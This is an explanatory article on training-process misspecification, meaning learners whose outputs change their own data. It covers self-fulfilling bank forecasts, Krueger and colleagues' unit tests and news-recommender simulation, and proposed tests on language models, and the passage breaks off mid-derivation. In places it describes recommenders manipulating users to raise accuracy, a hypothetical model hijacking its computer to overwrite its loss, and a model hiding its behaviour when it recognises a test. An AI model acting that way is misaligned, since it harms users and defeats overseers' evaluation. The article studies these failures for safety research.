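# Training-process misspecification: learning algorithms used where their assumptions fail

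## What a learning algorithm assumes about its data

Training-process misspecification is a mismatch between how a learning algorithm assumes its data arise and how they arise in use. It is not an established term. The assumption at issue is nearly always that the algorithm's answer does not affect which answer is right. This holds for a program that reads handwritten postcodes, since its reading cannot change what the sender wrote. It may fail for a program that forecasts bank failures, ranks news stories or flags patients who are likely to die, because people act on the output. Their actions then end up in the records developers use to score the program and train its successor.

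### Learning from examples and from rewards

*Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) describes how machine learning developers specify an objective function, which captures what they want a system to do, and a learning algorithm, which optimises the system for that objective. The algorithm adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers inside it), so developers don't set each one by hand. The learning algorithm also relies on its own assumptions, which differ from one kind of learning to another.

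Supervised learning uses examples that pair an input x with its correct label y. A loss function turns each error into a number. A common choice is the squared error, (p − y)², where p is the model's output. During training, developers search for the parameters with the lowest average loss on these examples and hope the average loss will also be low on new cases. The i.i.d. ("independent and identically distributed") assumption justifies this hope. Under this assumption, every example, past or future, comes independently from one distribution that stays the same whatever the learner outputs. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) writes D(h) for the distribution of data that results when someone publishes the predictor h. Supervised learning is the special case in which D(h) = D(h′) for any two predictors h and h′, so the choice of predictor doesn't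 affect the distribution.

Gradient descent is the usual way to find good parameters. At each step, it computes how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss, then moves all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers it. The standard computation assumes that the outcome y does not depend on the prediction p. If y is a constant, the slope of the loss (p − y)² with respect to p is 2(p − y). But if y is a price that rises by r whenever the published forecast p rises by one unit, the true slope is 2(p − y)(1 − r), and the standard computation omits the factor (1 − r). Treating the outcome as a constant even if the output affects it is called a stop-gradient. This happens by default when labels are read from a file, because stored labels are already constants.

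In online learning, the learner updates as examples arrive one after another. Some analyses assume that the stream is i.i.d., while others drop that assumption. The online algorithms on which Perdomo builds have a guarantee that holds for any sequence of questions and outcomes, even one chosen by an adversary. Over T rounds, the net mismatch between forecasts and outcomes grows only about as fast as √T, so the average per round shrinks towards zero. The guarantee therefore also holds when the public reacts to the forecasts. But it compares the forecasts only with the outcomes that occurred, not with those that other forecasts would have caused. Many systems that learn online have no such guarantee and apply supervised learning methods to a stream that their own outputs help to shape. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) gives online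 learning as a case where the theory rules out such influence but it can occur in practice.

Unlike supervised learning, reinforcement learning assumes that the learner influences its later data. The learner (an "agent") takes actions that change its environment and lead to rewards, and it aims for a high total reward over time. The agent succeeds through this influence, so the method has to track it. Abram Demski (2019) writes in *Partial Agency* that reinforcement learning tracks which strategies helped across time, while supervised learning credits a good score on a question only to the behaviour that produced that answer.

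Reinforcement learning still assumes that its data repeat, because an agent must face much the same situation many times to learn. Board games meet this assumption because each new game starts from the same position. In other settings, Demski notes, the theory tends to assume that the environment is ergodic, meaning that however badly the agent blunders, it eventually returns to the same state and can try again. The theory also tends to discount distant rewards, so that events far enough in the future hardly count. A tutoring program that treats each lesson as a separate episode would learn what keeps a pupil attentive until the end of the lesson, but it would not take into account that the same tricks leave the pupil bored by the next month.

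### Learners that are part of the world

The closest early statement of the general point is a 2019 comment by Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, in reply to Demski's essay. Shah asked the reader to imagine a learning process outside the universe that runs all of history with the agent in it, computes the reward, uses the result to improve the agent, and repeats until the agent can do no better. This process takes into account every effect of the agent's behaviour, however indirect.

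Actual learners are "embedded" in the sense of *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), meaning that they are part of the world they act on. Traditional models instead treat an agent as cleanly separated from its environment. An embedded learner cannot replay history, so it has to cut history into pieces and treat them as separate samples. Shah argues that any embedded process must therefore be "misspecified" relative to the ideal one. What the samples omit depends on how history is cut. Question-and-answer pairs omit the effect of one answer on the next pair, and episodes omit the effect of one episode on later ones. Transcripts of single games omit the opponent's change of strategy between games, so the learner plays a repeated contest as though it were a one-off. Demski replied that i.i.d. sampling is only an especially clear instance of something more general.

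As Shah uses the term, every real learner is misspecified, including systems that read postcodes. The narrower sense covers only learners whose outputs actually alter their data.

Several better-known failures can look like training-process misspecification from the outside. If the designers specify the wrong objective, the result is what Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) call specification gaming in *Goal Misgeneralization*. Goal misgeneralisation, the subject of their paper, can occur even when the specification is correct, because the trained system has learned a different goal that happened to fit the training situations. Distribution shift often has causes unrelated to the learner. Krueger and colleagues mention a crash-prediction algorithm that learned from summer data and then encounters snowy roads.

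### Which data an answer can change

When the learner causes the change, it matters which data it changes. In own-outcome influence, an answer changes the outcome it is scored against. Perdomo analyzes only this case. In his medical example, a model predicts a patient's heart disease from age and smoking history. The prediction affects the patient's treatment and habits, which in turn affect the chance of disease, but it doesn't change the patient's age or smoking history.

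Later-data influence means that a learner's answer changes the questions or outcomes it receives later. Krueger and colleagues call the resulting change auto-induced distributional shift, and their main example is a news recommender. A site that promotes inflammatory stories may attract readers with extreme views and put off moderate ones. It may also change the readers who stay, because exposure to a fake story makes it seem more accurate to them and so, presumably, makes them more interested in similar stories.

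One system can have both kinds of influence. A published warning about a bank may cause a run this month and also leave depositors more nervous by the time of next month's forecast. The distinction matters because the two kinds affect different scores. Own-outcome influence occurs before an answer is scored, so that answer's score already includes it. Later-data influence affects the scores of other answers, and whether the answer responsible receives any credit or blame depends on the learning algorithm.

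### A forecast that moves a bank

*The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) gives the standard illustration of own-outcome influence, a parable about the Last National Bank. In 1932 the bank is flourishing, with a large part of its resources in liquid form. Then a rumour spreads that it is insolvent. Enough depositors believe the rumour to form a queue, the queue alarms others, and within two days the bank is insolvent. Merton, a sociologist, thought this happened only in human affairs, because predictions of the return of Halley's comet do not influence its orbit. He defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false definition of a situation that evokes behaviour which makes it come true. A footnote describes the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", which changes behaviour in a way that makes the prophecy fail.

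A version with numbers makes the mechanism easier to follow. A forecaster studies a bank and publishes the probability p that it will suffer a run. Depositors read the forecast, and the true probability of a run becomes

f(p) = 0.3 + 0.6p.

If the forecaster publishes nothing, the probability of a run is 0.35. The rule f is the response function, and its slope measures how strongly the public reacts. Raising the published figure by ten percentage points raises the chance of a run by six. A published forecast of zero still leaves a chance of 0.3, slightly lower than if nothing were published, as if the forecast reassured some depositors. A forecast that a run is certain brings the chance to 0.9. *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, an essay on AI systems that answer questions, uses the same kind of function, but there f describes how the system's own beliefs about an event depend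 on the prediction it gives.

Now suppose the model has correctly learned, from records of a period when nobody published forecasts, that banks like this one suffer runs 35 per cent of the time. That figure is exactly right while the forecast is unpublished, but publishing it raises the probability of a run to 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.35 = 0.51. Among a thousand such banks, the forecaster expects 350 runs and sees about 510. More data from the earlier period would not help, because those data accurately describe a world without the forecast. If the forecaster corrects the figure to 0.51 and publishes again, the probability rises to about 0.61.

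It is hard to tell from the records alone whether a forecast helped cause the outcome it predicted. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, separates two elements in Merton's idea, a causal sequence and a misapprehension. In the causal sequence, a depositor believes the bank is insolvent and withdraws money, the withdrawal persuades a second depositor, both together persuade a third, and the bank fails. The misapprehension is that the people involved take the failure as proof that the bank was unsound all along. Merton wrote of a "reign of error", in which the prophet cites the course of events as evidence of having been right from the start. A supervised learner trained on records of the failure makes the same mistake, because its data contain a bank, its features and the label "run", and the label is the same whether the forecast provoked the run or the bank would have failed anyway.

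Biggs distinguishes the two by asking whether a different belief would have led to a different outcome. In the bank example, this means asking whether f is flat or sloped. The direct test is to vary the belief and observe the outcome. Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson did this in a school in the 1960s. They told teachers that certain pupils, whom they had picked at random, had unusually high potential, and then compared those pupils' later performance with that of the rest. Nobody can do this to banks at will. Biggs reports that economic historians instead test whether a bank's earlier finances and outside shocks predict its failure, and treat self-fulfilment as a plausible explanation for the failures that these factors don't explain. This is weak evidence, because those failures could also be due to anything else missing from the historians' data.

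### Ignoring influence and exploiting it

The forecaster who publishes 0.35 is wrong because they ignore the forecast's influence on the outcome. The opposite failure is to use that influence to make the outcome easier to predict. If only accuracy counts, a forecaster has a reason to publish an alarming forecast, because it can make a run very likely, and a very likely run is easier to predict than a toss-up. Krueger and colleagues open with a milder case, a recommender scored on how accurately it predicts what users will click. It can raise its score by predicting better or by changing its users so that they are easier to predict.

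They regard the second route, at least for news, as a form of cheating that results from a specification problem, because the designers asked for accuracy but could not easily specify which ways of achieving it were acceptable. In the exploiting cases, then, it is hard to distinguish a misspecified training process from a wrong objective. The distinction is much clearer in the ignoring cases. Readers of the bank forecast want accuracy, and the training aimed at accuracy, but the forecast is still wrong.

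Whether a learner exploits a way to improve its performance depends partly on how it is trained and what it is able to learn. Krueger and colleagues say that an incentive is *present* when some behaviour would improve performance. It is *revealed* to a learner that would come to perform the behaviour at better than chance rates, given enough capacity and training; otherwise it is *hidden*. A learner *pursues* the incentive if it actually behaves that way. For example, if a recommender's users differ in how predictable they are, an incentive to drive away the unpredictable ones is present. The incentive stays hidden from a myopic algorithm, which optimises each recommendation without regard to later ones. A change in the training method could reveal it even if the objective stayed the same. The learner still might not pursue it, perhaps because working out which stories drive people away is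 too hard. Good behaviour is therefore difficult to interpret, because a recommender that doesn't drive users away may have a hidden incentive to do so, or a revealed one that it lacks the skill to pursue.

An algorithm's influence on its data is not a fault in itself. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a system that warns drivers of imminent collisions. If it works, drivers brake and the predicted crashes do not happen. Merton called predictions that stop themselves from coming true "suicidal prophecies", and here the resulting change in the data is intended.

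### Whether a public forecast can be right

Publishing 0.35 makes 0.35 wrong, which raises the question of whether any published figure could be right. Economists worried about this well before Merton. According to Perdomo, Oskar Morgenstern argued in his 1928 thesis that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because public predictions can negate themselves. Replies came in 1954 from Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, on markets, and from Herbert Simon, in a paper on election polls. Both papers distinguish private predictions, which the forecaster does not publish, from public ones. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) summarizes the formal result of the market model. Let P be the public prediction and p = R(P) the value that follows from it. If R is continuous and bounded, there is some P* with R(P*) =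 P*. This P* is a fixed point of R, so the forecast is still correct after it is published.

The proof for a single probability needs no advanced mathematics. Because f(p) lies between 0 and 1, the gap f(p) − p is at least zero when p = 0 and at most zero when p = 1. If f is continuous, the gap must equal zero for some p from 0 to 1, and that p is a correct forecast. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which both 1954 papers use, extends this result to many quantities at once. The bank's response function is continuous and stays between 0 and 1, so it too has a correct public forecast, though this differs from the forecast that was correct when kept secret.

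Palacio-Vera objects that forecasters may never learn P* even if it exists, because they must know R, which covers every relation in the model, including how far the public will believe the announcement. His own model divides people into "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, and "trackers", who do the same. He gives bank runs as an example of an event involving only trackers. Among trackers, a fully believed public forecast can be correct even where no correct private forecast is possible, so the forecaster's obstacle is credibility. In a richer setting, exchange under uncertainty, Jordan (1980) found in *On the predictability of economic events* that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even for otherwise well-behaved economies, unless it is based on a very narrow class of data.

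The argument also depends on the probability of a run changing continuously with the published forecast. Suppose the government rescues any bank whose published probability of a run reaches 0.5. The actual probability is then 0.9 if the forecast is below 0.5 and 0.1 if it is 0.5 or higher. No forecast is correct, because every forecast below 0.5 is too low and every other forecast is too high.

Perdomo's theorem avoids both obstacles because it requires neither continuity nor advance knowledge of the response function. The forecaster only has to publish predictions and observe what follows, but may have to randomise. In the rescue example, a forecaster could publish 0.49 half the time and 0.51 the other half. The average forecast and the average frequency of runs would then both be 0.5. The forecasts would be correct in the sense that Perdomo attributes to the papers of 1954, but each one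 would differ from the true probability by 0.41.

Perdomo also considers tests stricter than agreement on average, which check whether forecasts match outcomes within groups of cases and at particular levels of the forecast. But he constructs a case in which a predictor passes all bounded tests of this kind and still explains none of the variance in outcomes. Its loss is also at least as high as that of any other predictor, when each is measured on the data that its own publication would produce. He points out that a forecaster could do better by steering outcomes rather than only matching them. In news recommendation, Krueger and colleagues call such steering cheating.

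## What training rewards when an answer changes later data

A news site that shows an inflammatory story today may have an audience that is easier to predict next week. Training encourages showing the story for this reason only if next week's better score counts in favour of today's choice. Ordinary gradient training doesn't count it that way, because of how the algorithm assigns credit.

### Where the gradient stops

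Consider a model that answers two questions in turn. It answers p₁ and then p₂, the outcomes are y₁ and y₂, and the loss on each question is the squared error. The answer p₁ doesn't affect its own outcome, but y₂ rises by r for each unit by which p₁ rises. If one of the model's parameters increases slightly, the total loss changes at the rate

2(p₁ − y₁)a₁ + 2(p₂ − y₂)a₂ − 2(p₂ − y₂)r a₁,

where a₁ and a₂ are the rates at which p₁ and p₂ change with the parameter. The terms without r measure how the loss would change if both outcomes stayed as they were. The term with r measures how the loss would change because p₁ moves y₂. Ordinary training leaves that term out. This is the stop-gradient again, except that the missing effect now runs from one example to another.

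In supervised learning, a good result on the later question leaves the parameters almost unchanged, so it does little to reinforce the model's earlier answer, even though the same parameters normally produce both answers. If the earlier answer made y₂ easy to predict and the model predicts it well, the error p₂ − y₂ is close to zero, and so is the update. Any extra error on the earlier question from giving that answer produces an update away from it.

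In pretraining, a language model learns to predict each next word of existing documents. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* points out that gradients flow through attention, which lets the model draw on its processing of earlier words when it processes a later one. Training therefore shapes earlier computation to help with later predictions. It also favours thinking ahead wherever that improves the next prediction, for example when the next word is a move in a chess game. But the document stays the same whatever the model predicts, so neither effect rewards the model for changing its data.

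### Who pays for manipulation and who gains

In *Partial Agency*, Demski treats a neural network as a collection of patterns that compete for influence over the output. Suppose one pattern gives a slightly worse answer to one question and thereby makes a later question much easier. Training immediately weakens that pattern for the worse answer. On the later question, training strengthens whichever patterns give the easy answer. Demski calls these patterns "parasites" when they benefit from the manipulation without helping to sustain it. Meanwhile, patterns that answer the earlier question without this manipulation grow stronger and can eventually take over.

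The manipulative pattern could survive if it also happened to be the one that exploits the easy question. Demski considers this fragile, because any other pattern that can give the same easy answer takes a share of the reward. He adds that developers should want the network to fail to coordinate with itself. This loses some accuracy that manipulation could have added, but a predictor is supposed to fit its beliefs to the world rather than change the world to match them. He calls the essay "very rough intuitions" and ends by asking whether anyone can formalise the argument.

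Shah's simpler explanation was that the algorithm assumes i.i.d. data, so it can't represent one answer's influence on the next question. Demski agreed at first, but later came to think that this assumption wasn't the real reason. His counterexample was Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that forecasts with a weighted mixture of all possible programs. After each observation, it multiplies each program's weight by the probability that the program gave to what happened. The method doesn't assume independent samples, yet Demski argued that it wouldn't systematically learn to manipulate its data either. The update ignores how much a program influenced the published forecast, so a program gets no credit for having made the world easier to predict.

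Even a mixture of two programs shows this. Suppose events come in pairs, and the first event of each pair is a coin toss. If the published probability for that event exceeds 0.7, the second event is certain to happen. Otherwise, the second event is also a coin toss. A manipulative program always gives the first event a probability of 0.9, while a freeloading program gives it 0.5. Both use the rule to give the second event its correct probability.

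Under the logarithmic loss (minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened), honest forecasts in an unmanipulated world lose 0.69 per event, or 1.39 per pair. When the manipulation works, the manipulative program loses less per pair, averaging 1.20 on the opening event and nothing on the closing one. But the freeloader loses only 0.69 per pair, because it forecasts the opening event honestly and still benefits from the manipulation on the closing one. Each pair multiplies the odds on the manipulative program by 1.8 if the opening event happens and by 0.2 if it doesn't, a typical factor of 0.6. Even if those odds start at 99 to 1, they typically fall below even after about nine pairs. The published forecast then falls below 0.7 and the manipulation stops.

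Shah replied that he had meant the i.i.d. assumption as a frequent cause, not as an explanation for every case. The two accounts are compatible because algorithms that treat their samples as independent cannot pass credit between them, and others, such as Solomonoff induction, cannot do so for other reasons.

### A model with a goal of its own

All of this concerns what the training algorithm reinforces, but the trained model might itself pursue a low loss, as Wei Dai, a writer on decision theory and AI safety, objected in a comment under *Partial Agency*. He granted that gradient descent wouldn't produce a model that manipulates future questions, but thought it might produce one that manipulates the current answer or its score. Suppose training produces a model that plans how to get a low number into the memory location where the computer stores the loss. This model would answer a very wide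 range of questions well, because good answers usually produce a low number. If it became capable enough, it could output a string that exploits a flaw in the software that reads its answers, take over the computer and overwrite the loss.

Another commenter doubted that training would produce such a goal, arguing that trained models are more likely to acquire simple goals closely tied to their input, much as evolution gave animals an aversion to pain rather than a concern for spreading their DNA. Dai answered that, if the training data were diverse enough, a model with a simple goal would score worse than one whose goal was a low stored loss, so sufficiently long training should favour the latter. Neither side had experiments to settle the disagreement.

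Demski accepted the objection and concluded that myopia is a weaker condition than he had suggested. In his essay, he also cautioned that if a network comes to contain a planner, the gradients may all run through that one structure, and few other patterns will have the information to benefit from it. The free-riding patterns that defeat a simple manipulative pattern would then be missing. But he noted that a planner need not care about later examples at all. Shah was more pessimistic about capable models. He thought that a model that could reason, and was actually trying to maximise something over the whole course of history, could work out which influence its training ignored. Demski replied that he was claiming only that training can favour short-sighted behaviour as long as the rules of the game stay intact.

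### Two targets and a shortcut

Krueger and colleagues tested which learning algorithms lead a learner to use its influence on later data. They built "unit tests", environments so simple that a learner will almost certainly pursue any incentive its algorithm reveals.

In the test for supervised learning, the learner predicts two numbers at every step. The target y₂ comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The target y₁ also has mean 0, but its variance is either σ² or zero, depending on a hidden state. The best prediction for both targets is always 0. But the learner can make y₁ perfectly predictable at the next step by predicting more than 0.5 for y₂, which reduces the variance of y₁ to zero.

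A prediction of c for y₂ has an expected squared error of 1 + c², so a prediction just above 0.5 has an expected error about 0.25 higher than a prediction of 0. But it also reduces the expected error at the next step by σ². A learner that always uses this shortcut has a total expected error of about 1.25 per step, against 1 + σ² for one that always predicts 0, so the shortcut reduces total error whenever σ² is more than about 0.25. However, the gradient on each step depends only on the error between the prediction for y₂ and the number drawn, and on average it pulls the prediction back towards 0.

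Plain gradient descent passed this test, as expected from the argument about credit. But this is weaker evidence than it looks, because the shortcut switches on abruptly at 0.5, so a tiny change in the prediction almost never changes the next state. Even if the gradient included a term for the effect on later data, that term would be zero nearly everywhere.

### A prisoner's dilemma against one's past self

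The test for reinforcement learning doesn't have this weakness, because there the learner's influence changes smoothly with its parameter. In each round the learner chooses to cooperate or defect, and its opponent's move is its own move from the round before. It doesn't observe that earlier move. The rewards are:

| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 1/2 | 0 |

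Cooperating lowers the learner's reward by 1/2 in the current round, whatever it did in the previous one, and raises its reward by 1 in the next. A learner that always cooperates receives 0 per round, while one that always defects receives −1/2. Krueger and colleagues count defection as the correct behaviour because they set the learner to maximise only its present reward. Cooperation represents any case where a learner accepts less reward now to improve its own future data.

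The learner has a single parameter, which sets its probability q of cooperating. With the last move fixed, raising q lowers the expected reward at a rate of 1/2. If the same q also governed the last move, the average reward would be (q − 1)/2, and raising q would increase it at a rate of 1/2. Maximising reward therefore means either never cooperating or always cooperating, depending only on whether the calculation treats the last move as fixed.

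The basic algorithm was REINFORCE, which makes an action more likely in proportion to the reward that follows it. The experimenters set its discount factor to zero, so only the reward in the same round counted, and the learner learned to defect. Given the current value of q, each move is drawn at random, independently of earlier moves, so earlier cooperation is as likely before a defection as before a cooperative move. Defection therefore scores better.

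### Selection among many learners

The results changed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training. This method trains many learners in parallel and, after every T steps, overwrites the worst 20 per cent with copies of learners from the best 20 per cent. It then randomly perturbs the learners' settings, in this case the learning rate (the size of each update). Gradient descent still trains each learner (the "inner loop"), while the copying is an "outer loop" of selection. The performance measure stayed the same, since the outer loop ranked learners only by their reward or loss on the last step of each interval.

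With this outer loop, learners often failed both tests. They gave inflated predictions for y₂ in the prediction test and cooperated with their future selves in the prisoner's dilemma. Large populations made failure more likely because they contain more learners that happen to be far-sighted, which the outer loop can then copy. Short intervals also made failure more likely because they give the outer loop more chances to act. The experiments used populations of 10, 100 and 1,000, and the failures appeared only when the population was large enough and the intervals were short.

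Gradient descent changes a parameter according to how the change would have improved a particular answer, whereas selection compares whole learners by their scores, regardless of how they got them. In the prediction test, each learner has its own copy of the environment, so a learner that accepts extra error earlier to make y₁ easy to predict is also the one that predicts y₁. If σ² is 1, its expected error is about 1.25, compared with 2 for an honest learner, so it ranks higher and the outer loop copies it.

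Selection has this effect only when the benefit of easier data goes to the learner that took on extra error to produce it, and not equally to its competitors. If all the learners faced one shared stream of data, an honest learner would get the same easy y₁ without the extra error, and its error would be only 1. In 2019 Demski raised this point with a reader who had argued that evolutionary algorithms would favour far-sighted models by default, and the reader withdrew the argument.

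A longer time horizon can't be the only reason the outer loop makes a difference, because the learners also cooperated when T was 1 and the outer loop used results from only one round at a time. Krueger and colleagues suggest that it relied on a correlation between rounds: a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated last round too, because its policy has hardly changed. By the formula above, a learner with q = 0.9 earns −0.05 on average and one with q = 0.1 earns −0.45, so ranking learners by a single round already favours cooperators.

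The paper's appendix works through an example with five cooperators. One switches to defection and earns 1/2 because its previous move was to cooperate. The algorithm replaces a second learner with a copy of the defector, and that learner also earns 1/2 in the next round. In that same round, the original defector is playing against its own earlier defection, so its reward falls to −1/2, the lowest in the group, and the algorithm overwrites it. Defection earns a higher reward only for one round after a learner adopts it, so it doesn't take over the population.

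Two control experiments separated the possible causes. In one, the experimenters replaced the copying in the outer loop with REINFORCE, which maximised the sum of rewards over the last T steps. The learners showed far-sighted behaviour only when T was greater than 1, so a longer horizon can produce this behaviour without population-based training. The other control removed the outer loop.

### Q-learning without foresight

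This control used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action and usually takes the one with the highest estimate. The experimenters again gave future rewards no weight. Each estimate was the average of the rewards that had followed the action. The learner chose at random 10 per cent of the time.

If both previous moves were equally common, defection would average 0 and cooperation −1/2, and the learner would defect. But a learner that usually repeats its last move gets most of its data from two cells of the table, cooperation after cooperation (0) and defection after defection (−1/2). Its average reward for cooperating can then be as high as its average for defecting. An occasional defection after a run of cooperation earns 1/2 and raises the estimate for defecting. Once that estimate is the higher of the two, the learner starts to defect and earns −1/2 each round, which lowers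 the estimate until the learner returns to cooperation.

In Krueger and colleagues' main example, the learner cooperated about 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three of five runs. In a larger set of 30 runs that included those five, 10 learners mostly cooperated. Their estimates for both actions stayed close to −0.07. The learners that settled on defection estimated its value at about −0.45 and that of cooperation at about −0.92. The cooperation persisted when the experimenters extended runs from 3,000 to 50,000 steps, though they don't claim to have proved that it would last forever.

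To produce these failures, the experimenters gave each learner an artificial memory in which defection had earned −1/2, and they set the opening state to "cooperated". Without this setup, the learner always came to defect. The experiment therefore shows that a learner can remain far-sighted even when its algorithm gives no weight to the future, but it gives little evidence of how often this would happen by accident.

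*Self-Play q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* proves that, under broad conditions, Q-learners playing against each other learn a cooperative rule called "win-stay, lose-shift" rather than permanent defection. These learners can respond to the previous round, which Krueger and colleagues' learner could not observe, so the proof doesn't confirm the earlier experiment. But it does make cooperation among Q-learners seem less likely to be peculiar to one set-up.

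The finding matters for safety methods that rely on short-sighted training. In *MONA* (2025), for example, researchers at Google DeepMind optimise an agent only for immediate or near-term rewards, and an overseer supplies the foresight by rewarding actions that look useful for the future. The Q-learning result means that setting the weight on future rewards to zero does not guarantee that a learner will behave short-sightedly, so developers also have to check the learning algorithm. The result is not evidence that MONA fails.

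### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping as a remedy. They run N learners in N copies of the environment and move every learner to a different copy at each step, in a fixed rotation. If N is larger than the number of steps between rounds of selection in the outer loop, no learner returns to the same copy before the next round. If a learner makes its environment easier, the benefit then goes to the next learner to arrive there.

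With context swapping, a learner's expected reward in the prisoner's dilemma becomes r − q/2 − 1/2, where q is its own probability of cooperating and r is the probability that the previous learner in the same environment cooperated. Cooperating therefore only lowers a learner's own score, while raising its successor's. Both effects hurt its rank in population-based training, which compares learners with each other. Context swapping in effect creates the freeloaders in Demski's argument, because every learner benefits from cooperation that lowered another learner's score.

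The method brought undesirable behaviour close to the level of plain training in both tests. The main exception was a population of 10 with an interval of one step, where learners still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time. The method was also effective against the REINFORCE outer loop, and with Q-learning it eliminated the cases in which a learner mostly cooperated. It requires that the copies not influence one another and that the same behaviour be right in all of them, and the tests were designed to meet both conditions.

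### A simulated news site

Krueger and colleagues then built a simulated news site to see whether algorithms that fail the unit tests also cause more drift in a setting closer to practice. The site has ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step, the simulation draws a user, with loyal types more likely to appear. The recommender puts one type of article in the top position, and the user clicks on an article according to their interests. The loyalty of that user type then grows by 0.03 times its interest in the top article, and its interest in that type of article increases by 0.003 before the simulation rescales the user type's interests.

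The recommender is a small neural network that learns by gradient descent to predict clicks. The experimenters ran 20 trials, each with 20 learners, and compared results with and without population-based training, using the same random seeds for both. They selected learners by accuracy every ten steps and left all other settings alone.

The designers built drift into this simulation, so it occurs even with plain training. After a few hundred steps, the audience usually consists almost entirely of one user type. Population-based training raised accuracy faster, but it also made the audience and its interests change faster, and the interests changed more overall. A recommender can gain from both changes because a uniform audience with strong interests is easier to predict.

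Better predictions might cause more drift, so the experimenters also compared recommenders at the same level of accuracy. Population-based training produced more drift than plain training only above about 60 per cent accuracy, and less below that. The experimenters take this to mean that only relatively strong learners can use the incentive that selection reveals. But the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the training method, because drift also raises accuracy. A recommender may have reached 60 per cent partly because its audience had already changed. The pattern held only when the user types started out about equally common and loyalty changed faster than interests.

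Context swapping failed here. All the copies start with the same audience, but the audiences soon diverge, so a recommender may move to users with different tastes, for whom what it has learned is wrong. Swapping mostly slowed learning when used without population-based training, and had no significant effect on the speed or amount of drift when used with it. A real news site would add another problem, because users talk to one another and the copies would not be independent.

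These are toy models. The learner in the prisoner's dilemma has one parameter, and Krueger and colleagues describe the news simulation as an extremely crude representation of reality. The unit tests support the claim that a change in the learning algorithm can change which influence a learner uses even when the performance measure stays the same, but they don't measure how common this is in deployed systems. A company that tries several versions of a recommender, each on its own group of users, and keeps the most accurate is also selecting among learners, but with far fewer candidates and rounds. The experiments suggest that both numbers matter.

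### Tests on language models

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, has written code to replicate parts of the prisoner's dilemma experiment. As of October 2026, though, no one appears to have published a full replication or reported running the test on a large language model. *Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test*, by one of the original paper's authors, proposes such a run. It starts from the difficulty that the unit tests evaluate learning algorithms, whereas a pretrained language model is the product of one and has to be told the goal.

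One way to run the test is to describe the game and the goal in a prompt. The result might depend heavily on the wording, and it would be hard to interpret because a model that cooperated might only be imitating the far-sighted people in its training data. The other way is to train the model on the game with reinforcement learning that rewards only the present round. If the model cooperated after that training, the author would treat it as fairly strong evidence that the model is malign, and would advise against deploying it until someone had investigated. But a capable model might recognise the test and hide its behaviour, since the paper is probably in its training data. A discussion of the proposal suggests using an invented language, so that the model is far enough from its training data to make imitation a less likely explanation for cooperation.

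Two studies of language models come close to the test. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* describes using reinforcement learning to train Kimi, a language model, in games against a copy of itself. Before this training, Kimi agreed in 0 of 20 attempts that cooperating with a copy is irrational, and afterwards it agreed in 18 of 20. The result shows a change in what Kimi says about such games. The copy also plays at the same time as Kimi, so the result gives no information about whether Kimi would accept a loss now to improve its later data.

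*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) examines how models play after training. Standard multi-agent reinforcement learning consistently failed to produce models that both cooperated and resisted exploitation. The researchers then used Advantage Alignment, an algorithm that accounts for how the other player learns. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the models it trained learned tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. The influence here is through another player rather than the model's own future examples. But as in the toy experiments, the same game produced different behaviour when the researchers changed which effects of an action the learning algorithm took into account.

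## Retraining on outcomes that earlier predictions have changed

When a model's predictions stop matching the outcomes, developers usually retrain it on newer records. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works, distinguishes exogenous changes in the data, which come from outside the model, from endogenous changes, which its deployment causes. If a hospital's patient population ages, an exogenous change, the hospital can update its model by retraining it on recent patients. After an endogenous change, the newer records show how people responded to the old model, and people may respond differently to the retrained one. Each time developers retrain and deploy the model, it changes the outcomes again.

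### The bank forecaster retrains

In the bank example, publishing the forecast p makes the probability of a run f(p) = 0.3 + 0.6p. The forecaster starts with 0.35, which was correct while forecasts stayed unpublished. Suppose the forecaster publishes one figure for a thousand similar banks each year, counts the runs, and publishes the observed frequency the next year. Leaving chance variation aside, the results are:

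| Published forecast | Runs per 1,000 banks | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 510 | 0.2755 |
| 0.51 | 606 | 0.2480 |
| 0.606 | 664 | 0.2266 |
| 0.664 | 698 | 0.2119 |
| 0.75 (the limit) | 750 | 0.1875 |

Each refit moves the forecast 40 per cent of the remaining distance to 0.75. At 0.75 the forecast equals the frequency of runs it produces, so retraining no longer changes it.

Anyone who monitored only the loss would call this a success. The average squared error is the sum of (p − f(p))², the forecast's own error, and f(p)(1 − f(p)), the unpredictability that remains even for someone who knows the true probability. Retraining reduces the first term from 0.0256 to zero and the second from 0.2499 to 0.1875. About 70 per cent of the improvement therefore comes from runs becoming so common that they are easier to predict. The forecasts end up accurate, but 750 banks in a thousand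 suffer runs, compared with 350 before anyone published a forecast. The forecaster never tried to cause a run, and each refit only corrected the mismatch left by the one before.

### Where the updates stop

Gradient descent moves towards the same forecast in smaller steps. Let y be 1 if a bank suffers a run and 0 if it doesn't, so that the loss is (p − y)². With the usual stop-gradient, the slope is 2(p − y), so a step of size α changes the forecast to p − 2α(p − y). Among banks whose depositors saw the forecast p, the average of y is f(p), so the average update is

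p → p − 2α(p − f(p)).

This update leaves p unchanged only if f(p) = p. Training raises a forecast below the true probability and lowers one above it. A full refit is the same update with α = 1/2.

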